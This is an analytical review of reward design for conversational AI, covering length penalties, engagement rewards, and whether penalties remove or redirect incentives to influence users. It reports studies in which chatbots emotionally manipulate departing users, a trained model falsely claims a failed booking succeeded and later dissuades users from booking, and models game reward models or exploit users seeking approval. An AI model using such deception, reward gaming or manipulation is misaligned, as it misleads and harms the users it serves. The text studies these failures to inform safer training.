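
Designers can also set a limit on the average length and let training find the penalty's weight. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, use this method to limit compensation rather than length. Their agent handles simulated customers' complaints about food deliveries and can offer a voucher as compensation. They want it to give vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations. The agent's reward is the customer's satisfaction plus a judge's score for each turn, minus the weight for each turn in which it offers compensation.

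After each training step, they compare the voucher rate with the limit and update the weight:

new weight = old weight + K₁ · current excess + K₂ · accumulated excess + K₃ · change in the excess

The three K's are fixed numbers, and the weight can't fall below zero. If the agent gives too many vouchers, the penalty on each one rises. If it stays under the limit for long enough, the penalty disappears. This makes the method attractive for controlling conversation length, because an ordinary penalty keeps rewarding shorter conversations, however short they already are.

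Gao and colleagues compared several versions of an agent with 7 billion parameters. Without a penalty, the agent gave vouchers in 38.8% of conversations, and customers rated their satisfaction at 2.60 out of 5. With a fixed penalty weight, the voucher rate fell to 24.6%, well below the 30% limit, and satisfaction fell to 2.52. The researchers tested only one fixed weight, and a lower one might have come closer to the limit. With the adjusted weight, satisfaction was 2.74 and the voucher rate was 30.8%, slightly over the limit. That rate reached 34.6% with a more cooperative mix of customers. A larger agent stayed below 30% in both tests.

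The main weakness of a limit on conversation length is that it applies to the average. Suppose 90 out of 100 users need four turns and the other ten need thirty, for an average of 6.6. To meet a limit of 6, the assistant has to cut 60 turns. It could skip one question with 60 of the easy users, but if each skipped question lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points, three of those users won't get a solution. Abandoning two of the ten difficult users at the start would also cut 60 turns and cause at most two failures, so it is the better way to meet the limit. Separate limits for easy and difficult problems would prevent this, if the designer can tell them apart in advance.

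The adjustment also loses its effect in groups where only length differs, because the division cancels out any halving of the weight. Such groups are probably less common in Gao and colleagues' work, since satisfaction and the judge's scores can take many values.

### A bonus for ending the conversation

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) train a tutor to help a simulated student with mathematics problems. They reward the tutor for ending the conversation instead of penalizing it for continuing. A lesson can last up to 16 turns, and the tutor receives a reward of 0.1 if it ends the lesson before that limit.

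Most of the reward comes from other sources. After the lesson, the student attempts the problem eight times, and the tutor earns the fraction of answers that are right, so each right answer adds 0.125. Judge models check whether the tutor gave the solution away and whether its manner was helpful. If any check fails, the tutor loses a fixed amount, which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues varied between 0 and 1.5. The tutor can also earn up to 0.5 for marking off its private reasoning correctly. It loses points for doing so incorrectly, and loses 0.5 if one of its messages exceeds the token limit.

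Unlike a turn penalty, the bonus doesn't shrink as the lesson goes on. Ending after three turns earns the same 0.1 as ending after thirteen, and the training uses no discounting. The tutor therefore loses nothing by continuing unless it reaches the limit. At that point, continuing has to raise the student's expected success by more than 10 percentage points to outweigh the lost bonus, which is a little less than one more right answer out of eight.

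Group-relative training can also magnify this bonus. If eight lessons are otherwise equal and only one ends before the limit, that lesson gets an advantage of about +2.47 and the others about −0.35, whatever the size of the bonus. Once all eight end before the limit, they tie again and the bonus has no further effect. Under a turn penalty, the shortest lesson would still score highest.

The bonus doesn't depend on whether the student learned anything. The judges might not detect a lesson that stopped too soon, because they are instructed to look for revealed solutions, overlong or broken-off messages, and an unnatural tone. A tutor that says almost nothing also avoids revealing the solution. The tutor's instructions do ask it not to end a lesson prematurely, but doing so lowers the reward only through its effect on the student's results.

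Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues don't report how long the lessons lasted or how often the tutor ended one too early, and they don't compare training with and without the bonus. The students' results are indirect evidence of whether the tutor stopped too early. The untrained tutor raised the share of right answers by 11.3 percentage points, and one trained with a deduction of 0.75 for objections from the judges raised it by 25.3, so the trained tutor can't usually have stopped before it had helped. In another version, they removed the student's results from the reward, and the improvement fell to 7.6 points, less than before training. The tutor would produce that result if it ended lessons too soon or if it stayed to the end but withheld too much.

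## Engagement rewards set against length penalties

If an assistant's reward includes engagement, part of a length penalty only cancels the reward for keeping the user involved. Whether the penalty can do that depends on how the designer measures engagement, which can mean several different quantities.

### What designers count as engagement

One measure of engagement is a judge's rating, such as the interactivity score in Wu and colleagues' reward. This rating can rise without extra turns, for example when the assistant asks a better question.

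In *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) use the total number of tokens in the user's replies as a stand-in for engagement. They also point out that many providers charge by the token, so longer replies bring in more money.

A designer can also count turns per session, as Jarboui and Memari (2025) do in *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* for a shopping assistant that their company, Gorgias, built.

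Finally, a designer can look at whether users come back on later days. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper uses two measures of engagement over a week. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active. Depth is the total activity of users who were active at all, so it rises with longer conversations or more of them.

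A turn penalty directly offsets a reward for turns per session, as does a token penalty for a reward for long user replies if it counts the user's text. If the engagement reward adds 0.0003 for each token the user writes and the penalty subtracts 0.0005, the assistant gets the most reward by keeping the user's replies short.

A judge's score has no fixed relation to length, so a length penalty outweighs some gains in the score but not others. With a penalty of 0.05 per turn, an extra question that raises the score from 0.60 to 0.70 still increases the reward, while one that raises it only to 0.64 decreases it. A reward for the user returning tomorrow doesn't depend on anything the penalty counts in today's conversation.

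### One penalty for two groups of users

Suppose each turn earns e in engagement reward and loses c to the length penalty. A turn that does nothing for the task then changes the reward by e − c. If e is larger than c, adding such turns raises the reward until something ends the conversation. Raising the penalty doesn't change which length is best until c reaches e. At that point the extra turns have no effect on the reward, and any further increase in c makes them lower it.

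No single penalty can be at that point for every user, because a turn brings more engagement from some users than from others. The table assumes two groups of equal size, a penalty of 0.04 per turn, and a reward of 1 for success.

| | Easily held users (e = 0.06) | Other users (e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in reward from one useless turn | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Change in reward from ten useless turns | +0.20 | −0.20 |
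| Break-even change in the chance of success | −2 percentage points | +2 percentage points |

The same penalty gives the assistant an incentive to prolong dialogues with easily held users and to cut them short with the others. With easily held users, the assistant raises its reward by adding a turn that lowers the chance of success by 1.5 percentage points. With the others, it raises its reward by leaving out a question that would have improved the chance of success by 1.5 points. The average engagement per turn is 0.04, exactly the size of the penalty, so a designer who looked only at averages would wrongly conclude that length no longer mattered.

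The assistant can respond to this difference only if it can tell the groups apart, which it may be unable to do at the start of a conversation. But users who stay are more likely to be easily held. Suppose easily held users accept each offer to continue 90% of the time and the others accept 60% of the time. After five offers, 59% of the easily held users are still there, compared with 8% of the others, so 88% of the remaining users are easily held. Another turn now earns about 0.055 in engagement on average. Prolonging the conversation therefore raises the reward by about 0.015 per turn, even if the assistant knows only that the user hasn't left.

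A higher penalty doesn't solve the problem. At 0.06 per turn, length is neutral for users who are easy to keep engaged, but a question to anyone else has to raise the chance of success by 4 percentage points to be worth asking. Setting the penalty separately for each user, at 0.06 for some and 0.02 for others, would cancel the engagement reward exactly. Leaving engagement out of the reward would have the same effect without requiring an estimate of e.

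Setting e close to c also does little to weaken the incentive to prolong or shorten a conversation, because group-relative training magnifies small differences in reward. Among successful conversations that differ only in length, training favors the longest almost as strongly when e exceeds c by 0.001 as when it exceeds c by 0.1.

### When engagement levels off or falls

The designer can limit padding by capping the engagement reward for a conversation. With easily held users and a cap of 0.30, engagement reaches the cap after five turns, and each further turn lowers the total reward by the full 0.04. Leaving success aside, the assistant scores highest with exactly five turns, at 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. It still has a reason to pad a task that needs two turns, but only up to five.

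When a task needs eight turns, engagement offsets none of the penalty for the last three, so a question at that stage has to raise the chance of success by 4 percentage points to be worth asking. The cap limits the incentive to prolong short tasks, but it also makes ending long ones early more attractive as they near completion. For users whose engagement adds only 0.02 per turn to the reward, the cap has no effect until the fifteenth turn.

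The cap has to apply to the whole conversation. The judge in *CollabBench*, for example, scores every step of a game between 0 and 1, and adding such scores would again reward extra steps.

The engagement reward might also rise and then fall, for instance because a judge marks down conversations that drag. Suppose turn n adds 0.10 − 0.01n to the reward, so the first turn adds 0.09, the sixth adds 0.04, and turns after the tenth reduce it. Again leaving success aside, the best length is nine or ten turns without a penalty, five or six with a penalty of 0.04 per turn, and three or four with a penalty of 0.06.

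When engagement fades over the conversation, changing the penalty moves the stopping point gradually, whereas with constant engagement it switches the best length between the shortest and longest possible. Differences between users also matter less. For a user whose engagement adds 0.02 more reward on every turn, the best length at a penalty of 0.04 is seven or eight turns instead of five or six. But the best stopping point comes when the user's interest has fallen to the level of the penalty, which may be well before they have an answer or long after.

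### Coming back tomorrow

Suppose the assistant also earns 0.5 whenever the user returns the next day. It can end a four-turn conversation with a plain goodbye, after which 30% of users return, or with a teaser about something it will tell them tomorrow, after which 40% return. The expected reward for returning is 0.15 with the goodbye and 0.20 with the teaser. A penalty of c per turn subtracts 4c from both, so the teaser earns 0.05 more however large c is. The penalty matters only if the teaser adds length, and a teaser that needs its own turn still raises the reward as long as c is below 0.05.

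This assumes that training scores each conversation separately. If it adds up rewards over several days, tomorrow's length penalties offset part of the reward for the user coming back. At 0.05 per turn, another four-turn conversation would lose 0.20, reducing the net reward for coming back from 0.50 to 0.30, before any reward for what the user achieves tomorrow. The incentive is smaller but still there. Spreading a ten-turn task over two days would also earn the reward for coming back, while the total length penalty would be the same as for finishing in one sitting.

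A company can discourage long sessions and still want users to return. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to add reminders to take a break during long sessions. None of this describes a training reward, but a reward based on these aims would discourage long sessions while keeping the incentive to bring people back.

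Frequent return visits are some evidence of usefulness, since people have had time to think about whether the last one was worth it. But people also return out of habit, or because their problem wasn't solved, as when someone asks the same question the next day because their program still crashes.

Longer sessions may also be linked to earlier returns. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), which studies a content platform rather than a chatbot, compared sessions above and below nine cutoffs between 2 and 38 minutes. Users came back sooner after the longer sessions in every comparison, by about 2.7 hours at the median with a 20-minute cutoff. If long sessions caused the earlier return, a length penalty would reduce returns. The data can't establish that, because keen users probably both stay longer and come back sooner. The study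 also found that large amounts of shallow browsing were often a misleading sign of long-term use, so even a designer who only wanted people to return would have reason not to reward activity alone.

### Three systems built to engage

SCOPE, the method of Chen, Niu and colleagues, leaves the language model unchanged but changes how the system picks each reply. The model generates several candidates, and smaller models predict how the conversation would continue after each one. These predictions are fast because they use numerical representations of meaning instead of text. SCOPE then chooses the candidate with the highest predicted total reward over the coming turns. In one set of experiments, that reward was the length of the user's replies.

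Over 100 conversation openings, simulated users wrote about 150 tokens more per conversation with SCOPE than with simpler ways of choosing replies. SCOPE did poorly when it planned only a short way ahead, and the gains from planning further levelled off at about four turns. The simulated users also asked more questions, 3.31 per conversation compared with 2.95 to 2.99. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of real engagement, but it could also mean that the chosen replies left more unexplained.

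The paper describes no length or efficiency term in this reward. Every conversation had five turns, so the extra length came entirely from getting users to write more in each turn. A penalty on the number of turns would have subtracted the same amount from every candidate and changed none of the choices.

CharacterFlywheel trains a model in repeated rounds. Annotators compare replies by how engaging they are, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training favors replies that the reward model scores highly. This method rewards single replies in existing conversations rather than whole conversations. To test a new version, Nie and colleagues give it to a random group of users for a week and compare them with users of the old one. Most of the eight public versions raised engagement, by as much as 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

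On conversations from ordinary users, the reward model preferred the twelfth version's replies to those of the previous version in 70.7% of cases, the highest rate of any version. Yet depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, and breadth didn't change. On conversations from internal testing, the reward model preferred the new replies in only 43.7% of cases. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and recommend keeping the preference rate below 65%.

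Their own figures don't fit that limit well. Two versions later, the rate was 68.1%, and breadth rose by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. The failed version stands out for the wide gap between the two preference rates, though a single failure is weak evidence. Either way, a model can get better at earning a reward for predicted engagement while real people use it less.

Nie and colleagues penalized overlong replies because the model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, but they describe no penalty on the number of turns or the length of a conversation. Between the first public version and the last, the average reply shrank from 67.8 tokens to 44.8, while most new versions raised engagement. Short replies can therefore hold people's attention. Attention also depends on more than text. Breadth rose by 2.1% when the model began sending pictures without being asked, although that version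 included other improvements too.

The shopping assistant follows a fixed rule and has no trained reward. It searches the shop's catalogue for what the customer seems to want and checks how the match scores are spread. If a few products stand out, it recommends one, but if many match about equally well, it asks a question. How vague a search is depends on the catalogue, so "nails" is vague in a shop that sells hundreds of nail products but precise in one that sells three.

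Jarboui and Memari compared this rule with an earlier version in which a language model decided when to ask. Real customers had longer conversations under the new rule. Purchases rose slightly, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the paper gives no figure. The rule contains no length or turn penalty, and longer conversations were the stated goal, so the test counted each extra round as a success whether or not it helped the customer. Almost 70% of a million opening messages asked about a product's details, use or availability, so many customers probably had a product in mind. The new rule's questions might still have led some of them to a more suitable product, which a count of purchases wouldn't show.

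### The case for rewarding engagement

A task score minus a length penalty can miss much of what makes a conversation worthwhile, such as what a student learns for the next exercise or the company a lonely person gets. It can also miss what people discover about their own goals, since someone planning a kitchen may find out what they want only by talking about it.

None of the three systems above provides evidence on learning or loneliness. CollabBench comes closest to testing whether people value an engaging partner. Its reward gives the agent credit for sending messages, for finishing the game efficiently, and for how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic a judge rates each step. Fifteen people played a household game with the untrained model, a version trained only for efficiency, and the fully trained version. Both trained versions finished in fewer steps than the untrained one. Participants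 rated the fully trained version much higher on all three qualities and described the efficiency-only version as efficient but cold. With so few participants, this is only a first indication that rewarding engagement needn't make the work take longer when the reward also favors finishing.

When a longer conversation helps by uncovering information, a designer can reward that discovery directly. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) starts from a score for how well the assistant's answer covers what it should, minus a penalty for each turn. To identify useful questions, it credits each one for the new information it draws out, up to a cap, and for how well the conversation can go from there. A question that draws out nothing gets only the average prospects at that point, minus the turn penalty. The incentive to continue disappears once there is nothing left to find out, whereas a reward for talking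 would preserve that incentive.

Tutoring can be rewarded in a similar way. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rewarded their tutor for how well the student did on later attempts, so a longer lesson raised the reward only if it helped. Companionship is harder to reward this way because no test at the end can measure it. Asking people a week later whether they were glad of the conversation would give better evidence than counting its turns, but the answers would arrive slowly and many people wouldn't reply.

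### The case against

A reward for engagement favors whatever keeps people talking, including good explanations, flattery and emotional appeals when they try to say goodbye. It can therefore prolong a useless dialogue. In Nie and colleagues' data from real users, people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up would learn to favor flattery. People also tended to give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, which favored wordy answers over questions and could cut a useful dialogue short.

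They also trained a model to predict whether the user would write back within ten minutes, which is close to e in the calculation above. They used it to help choose training examples, but considered such user signals too easy to exploit as a direct reward.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) suggests what such a prediction might detect. Some people in these logs exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages, adjusting for how far it had already gone. Conversations also continued longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

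Romance may have kept these people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have turned romantic. Either way, a model trained on such logs to predict whether users continue would learn the association and score romantic replies higher. If these users also bring more engagement per turn than others do, a flat length penalty is most likely to be too small for them.

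## Does a penalty remove the incentive or redirect it?

When a reward favors keeping users involved, a length penalty can remove or redirect the incentive to prolong the conversation. It removes the incentive if no way of prolonging the conversation still increases the total reward. It redirects the incentive if one way no longer increases the total reward but another, which the penalty doesn't measure, still does.

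Suppose an assistant can hold a user's interest in two ways. It can add a needless exchange, which earns 0.06 in engagement reward, and it can end with a teaser that makes the user more likely to come back, which earns 0.05 and adds no length. Without a penalty, the assistant earns the most by doing both, for a total of 0.11. With a penalty of 0.08 per turn, the needless exchange brings a net loss of 0.02, so the assistant earns the most by dropping it and keeping the teaser. The assistant still has an incentive to influence the user, but the user wastes less time.

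If the assistant can use either a needless exchange or a teaser but not both, the penalty makes teasers more common, because it makes the needless exchange worth less than the teaser when it would otherwise be worth more. But finding teasers in a penalized assistant doesn't show that the penalty caused them, because the assistant might have used them just as often without it.

The argument for expecting redirection has three premises:

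1. The reward still values something that depends on the user's state or judgement.
2. The penalty counts only some of the ways to affect it.
3. Training finds the ways that the penalty doesn't count.

If all three are true, influence on the user changes form instead of disappearing.

### What the reward still values

The first premise is true of any reward that depends on how users feel. *RLVER* (2025), for example, trains a model to be empathetic, using a simulated user's emotions as the reward. One version of the simulated user has a goal, such as analyzing a problem, but may respond well to general encouragement that doesn't help with that goal. A more demanding version responds well only if the model addresses the goal. With the first version, the model can easily earn reward with a sentence of encouragement, and a length penalty would make that sentence more rewarding relative to a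 long analysis.

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) acknowledges that designers could use simulated rewards to optimize for addictive behavior, though its stated focus is long-term satisfaction and constructive engagement. Training responds only to the simulator's score, so the outcome depends on whether that score distinguishes constructive from addictive engagement.

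The premise is false for some of the rewards in earlier sections. The objective that Zeng and colleagues define can include any cost that matters to the user, even personal experience, but the reward they used contains only task performance and the effort penalty. The user's requirements are fixed before the conversation starts, so the assistant can't change them. If it persuades the simulated user to like a program that fails its tests, the score stays the same.

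Many rewards fall in between. Wu and colleagues check the finished work independently, but a judge's opinion of how engaging the conversation was can add as much to the reward as a correct answer.

### One line at the goodbye

The second premise is hard to avoid, because a designer can count words and turns but has no similar unit for influence. A few words can hold someone's attention if they come at the right moment. The best evidence for this comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which studied how companion apps reply when users say goodbye.

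Users said goodbye in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones. The users who announce that they are leaving are therefore often the most involved.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges before saying goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. They collected 200 replies per app. PolyBuzz used emotional manipulation in 59.0% of its replies, Talkie in 57.0%, Replika in 31.0%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. These five averaged 37.4%. Flourish never used it, and including Flourish lowers the average to 31%.

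The most common tactic, in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), or hinted at something the user would miss (16%). In 13%, the chatbot wrote as if it could physically stop the user from going, and in 3% it ignored the goodbye. The shares total more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

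To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes. Each participant then had to send a farewell and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, among other things, whether they would stop using such an app.

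| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 |
| Presses for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 |

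Every manipulative reply kept people talking longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, seems to refer to the promise of one more thing, which added 3.37 messages to an average of 0.23. This amounted to less than a minute and a half of extra conversation. Participants were finishing a paid task rather than leaving a companion they had chosen, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for regular users.

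Participants rated how they had felt right after the reply, and De Freitas and colleagues estimated how much of the effect each emotion explained. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of it, while curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the promise of one more thing. Anger helped explain why people wrote more messages and words after each of the manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, probably because annoyed people wrote brief objections and left.

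Among people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75.4% repeated that they were leaving, and 42.8% were polite about it. One participant assured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough". If engagement were measured by counting messages, these replies would count the same as those from people who had changed their minds.

The experiment assigned replies at random but not emotions, so the role of curiosity is less certain than the effect of the replies. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, rated curiosity accounted for only 0.25 to 0.30 extra messages after a reply that promised one more thing. That is less than a tenth of the effect if the promise added about as many messages as before. People may have asked what the one more thing was simply because the promise called for a response.

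The follow-up also varied the length of the conversation before the goodbye. The promise worked about equally well after 5 minutes and after 15, so a penalty that shortens conversations wouldn't necessarily make such a message less effective.

All six replies in the first experiment were 12 or 13 words long, so a token penalty on the reply itself would be almost the same for the neutral farewell as for the most effective hook.

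A penalty on the whole conversation would also count the messages after the hook. At 0.05 per turn, the 3.37 additional messages would lower the reward by about 0.17. The user wrote about 15 more words, or 20 tokens. If the chatbot answered each message with 45 tokens, about the average for Meta's characters, the additional text would total about 170 tokens. At 0.0005 per token, that would lower the reward by 0.09. The hook would then increase the total reward only if the additional messages added more engagement reward than the penalty subtracted.

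Whether the penalty deters the hook depends on how much of the conversation training counts. The hook incurs no additional penalty if training scores each reply alone or ends the simulation at the goodbye, or if the hook takes effect the next day.

Users' reactions wouldn't necessarily deter attempts to prolong a conversation either. Responding to a goodbye with the promise of one more thing kept participants talking longest. They rated this as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but were no more inclined to quit the app. Needy and coercive replies provoked much more backlash and kept people for less time.

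### Whether training finds what the penalty misses

The closest support for the third premise comes from an experiment that used a filter instead of a length penalty. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one of their four settings, a user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant can see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

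Williams and colleagues then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to find harmful conversations and remove them from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. It had occasionally done this when trained without the filter, but with the filter this became its main tactic.

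This is redirection in training, although a filter isn't a length penalty and these conversations lasted only two turns. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, training was too unstable to produce much more harmful behavior than it had with one or two, so there is little evidence about manipulation that develops over a long conversation. Filtering often reduced harm in the other settings, so blocking one tactic doesn't always lead to another.

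Scoring several turns together did not by itself prevent such gaming in the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, where quality declined while the reward kept rising. A reward model that sees the earlier replies can detect a repeated trick, but training on several turns failed in much the same way as training on single replies. Some of the same habits appeared in both, including stacking several questions in one message and asking questions that offered the patient a choice of options.

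They also tried to repair the reward model used for single-reply training. They added about 15,000 pairs to its 30,000 training examples, each matching a good reply with a reply to the same prompt that used a known trick. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one. Training against it led to the same rise and decline, with mostly different tricks.

This supports the third premise, since removing the known ways to exploit the reward left others that the model could learn. But the tricks were mostly habits of wording, which an assistant can acquire much more easily than a strategy for influencing someone. In training on single replies, for example, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

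The choice of model also affects whether training produces harmful strategies. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of Williams and colleagues' settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded bad advice that pleased them, such as encouragement to start smoking to stay thin.

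Larger models exploited these users less when playing a life coach, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation, on a scale from −1 to 1. They exploited them more when acting as a general chatbot giving advice or discussing politics, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute this partly to the therapist role, which seems to make larger models more cautious, and partly to larger models' greater skill at recognizing from writing style that a user wants approval.

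In the coaching setting, two much larger models without safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, so safety training seems to explain the protection. A safety-trained model may produce harmful replies too rarely for group-relative training to reinforce them.

That protection may depend on the amount of training. Each run by Eshuijs and colleagues sampled 3,000 replies. A tactic that a model uses once in 10,000 replies has only a 26% chance of appearing in a run of that size, but would appear about a thousand times in a run of ten million replies. Training would reinforce the tactic only if those replies scored well, but a small experiment that finds no redirection is still weak evidence about rare tactics in a large one.

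### The case for suppression

Redirection is least likely when an independent check decides whether the task succeeded and nothing rewards engagement. Suppose a coding assistant's reward is the share of hidden tests its program passes, minus a deduction for turns and text. Flattering the user doesn't change the test results, and the tests still check the original requirements even if the assistant persuades the user to accept a simpler program. The assistant also earns nothing for getting the user to come back the next day.

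The first premise is false here, so the forms of influence that the penalty leaves out hardly matter. The assistant may still use fewer words over more turns, or the reverse, or gain from failing quickly, but it can do these things without trying to influence the user's feelings.

A fixed standard of success can also penalize a helpful change of plan. Someone who asks for a complicated program may realize during the conversation that a simple one would do. If the tests still check for the complicated version, the simple one is scored as a failure. Judging success by the user's final opinion would solve this, but it would also restore the incentive to influence that opinion.

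Penalties can also work well on what they measure. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), which trains models on single replies, answers grew rapidly without a length penalty and stayed shorter with one. The private reasoning before each answer grew only with the penalty. The paper presents this as a sign of better reasoning. It could also mean that some of the text moved into the reasoning, which the user doesn't read, so the penalty would still save the user time.

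A designer can also penalise more habits as training goes on. Baldo and colleagues had a language model examine a sample of replies every five training steps, look for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and write new penalties for them. A judge then deducted 0.5 points for each of these habits it found in a reply. After ordinary training on single replies, over 90% of replies had at least one of these habits, with an average of more than four per reply. With the evolving penalties, the average was below two. The final score on a separate counselling test was also higher, at 3.80 compared with 3.37.

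This is evidence that designers can suppress much of the gaming if they keep looking for new forms of it, but the method requires a judge that can detect those forms. The judge in Williams and colleagues' experiment often let through remarks about the weather in New York, which look like ordinary conversation and are harder to detect than "Okay" at the start of a reply.

### Where the influence could go

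A penalty may lead an assistant to send **fewer but longer messages**, though the evidence from training is weak. Under a penalty on both turns and text, one version of Zeng and colleagues' coding assistant took fewer turns without writing less text. This changes how the assistant divides up its text, but doesn't imply that it has more influence over the user.

A length penalty might lead an assistant to split one long conversation into several short ones, though no experiment has shown this. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) includes both repeated and prolonged interaction in its category of manipulative engagement. Companies can also profit from short sessions. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of AI companions, described limits on dialogue, which the paper regards as a way to make money from continued use.

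Heavy use can consist of many short conversations. The logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* contain 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. They span 4,761 conversations, about 250 per person, and half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer. One user had the chatbot write a text that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another. A penalty that resets with each conversation wouldn't reflect the total time such a person spends.

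Whether splitting a conversation in two increases the total reward depends on the formula. A flat penalty per turn adds up to the same total either way, while a ceiling on the penalty makes splitting less attractive. In Wu and colleagues' scheme for mathematics, a 4,000-token conversation loses 1 point, while two 2,000-token conversations lose 1 point each. A turn limit or a discount on later rewards makes splitting more attractive, because both start again with each new conversation.

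So far, researchers have observed **stronger emotional hooks per word** only in products and in models with special instructions. In their farewell study, De Freitas and colleagues found such hooks in five apps, but don't know whether they came from training, the developers' instructions or something else. Nothing suggests that a length penalty produced them. *CogManip* (2026) instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue goals such as sustaining the dialogue or making the user more dependent, and the model shifted towards emotional control. The paper suggests that such goals may lead models to replace open manipulation with more covert emotional strategies. That fits redirection, but the test used instructions rather than training and included several goals besides keeping users talking.

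Romantic messages might be another such hook, since conversations in the logs of delusional users continued more than twice as long after them. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do so within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

These are correlations. The analysis adjusts for a message's relative position in its conversation, but a message halfway through a long conversation has more messages after it than one halfway through a short conversation. The result may mainly reflect that romance is more common in long conversations, whether or not it made them long. Most of the labels also come from a language model, and in a sample of cases they matched the majority label from human raters 77.9% of the time. Since all 19 people had reported harm, the pattern may not apply to ordinary users.

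A length penalty could redirect the incentive toward getting the user to declare satisfaction early or to want less. Williams and colleagues observed this in training, but under a filter. For example, if the assistant persuades a user not to take a trip, the user no longer needs a booking and the assistant doesn't have to admit that it failed to make one.

A length penalty could encourage an assistant to claim success falsely. Suppose a flight booking fails. An honest assistant admits the error and needs four more turns to find another flight, while a dishonest one says the booking went through, and the user leaves happy. At 0.05 per turn, the penalty leaves the honest assistant with 0.20 less reward than the dishonest one, in addition to any bad rating for admitting the error. This makes lying more attractive if success is judged by whether the user seems satisfied, but the lie fails regardless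 of the penalty if success requires that a ticket exists.

In an example from *EIBench* (2026), a customer demands a full refund 35 days after a purchase, although the shop allows refunds only within 14. The untrained model keeps repeating the policy, and the customer gets angrier. A model trained on the simulated customer's emotions acknowledges how they feel, asks what is wrong and offers a different solution, which they accept. The customer settles for less than they asked for, but the solution may have suited them well. An emotional score would rise whether the model had served the customer well or skilfully dissuaded them, so it can't distinguish the two.

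When Nie and colleagues trained reward models on user signals, the models relied too much on how pleased the user had seemed in earlier turns and too little on the quality of the latest reply. An assistant trained on such a reward could gain from winning praise early, because its later replies would then score higher than they deserved.

**Discouraging follow-up questions.** An assistant could discourage follow-up questions by sounding more certain than it should or by leaving out a warning that would have prompted them, though this too is only an argument. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, models learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices because users who went ahead gave better ratings. Their reward had no length penalty, but a penalty would add to the incentive because leaving out drawbacks also shortens the response.

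User ratings can also work against a turn penalty. Eshuijs and colleagues found that cautions and refusals lowered the reward, while asking the user a question raised it in both advice settings. A turn penalty would then discourage questions that the rest of the reward encourages, and the net incentive would depend on whether the penalty or the reward for asking was larger.

### The missing experiment

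No published experiment seems to have trained the same assistant with and without a length penalty and then measured manipulation. Williams et al. and Eshuijs et al. measure manipulation but describe no length penalty. The experiments that vary the penalty measure success, length and effort.

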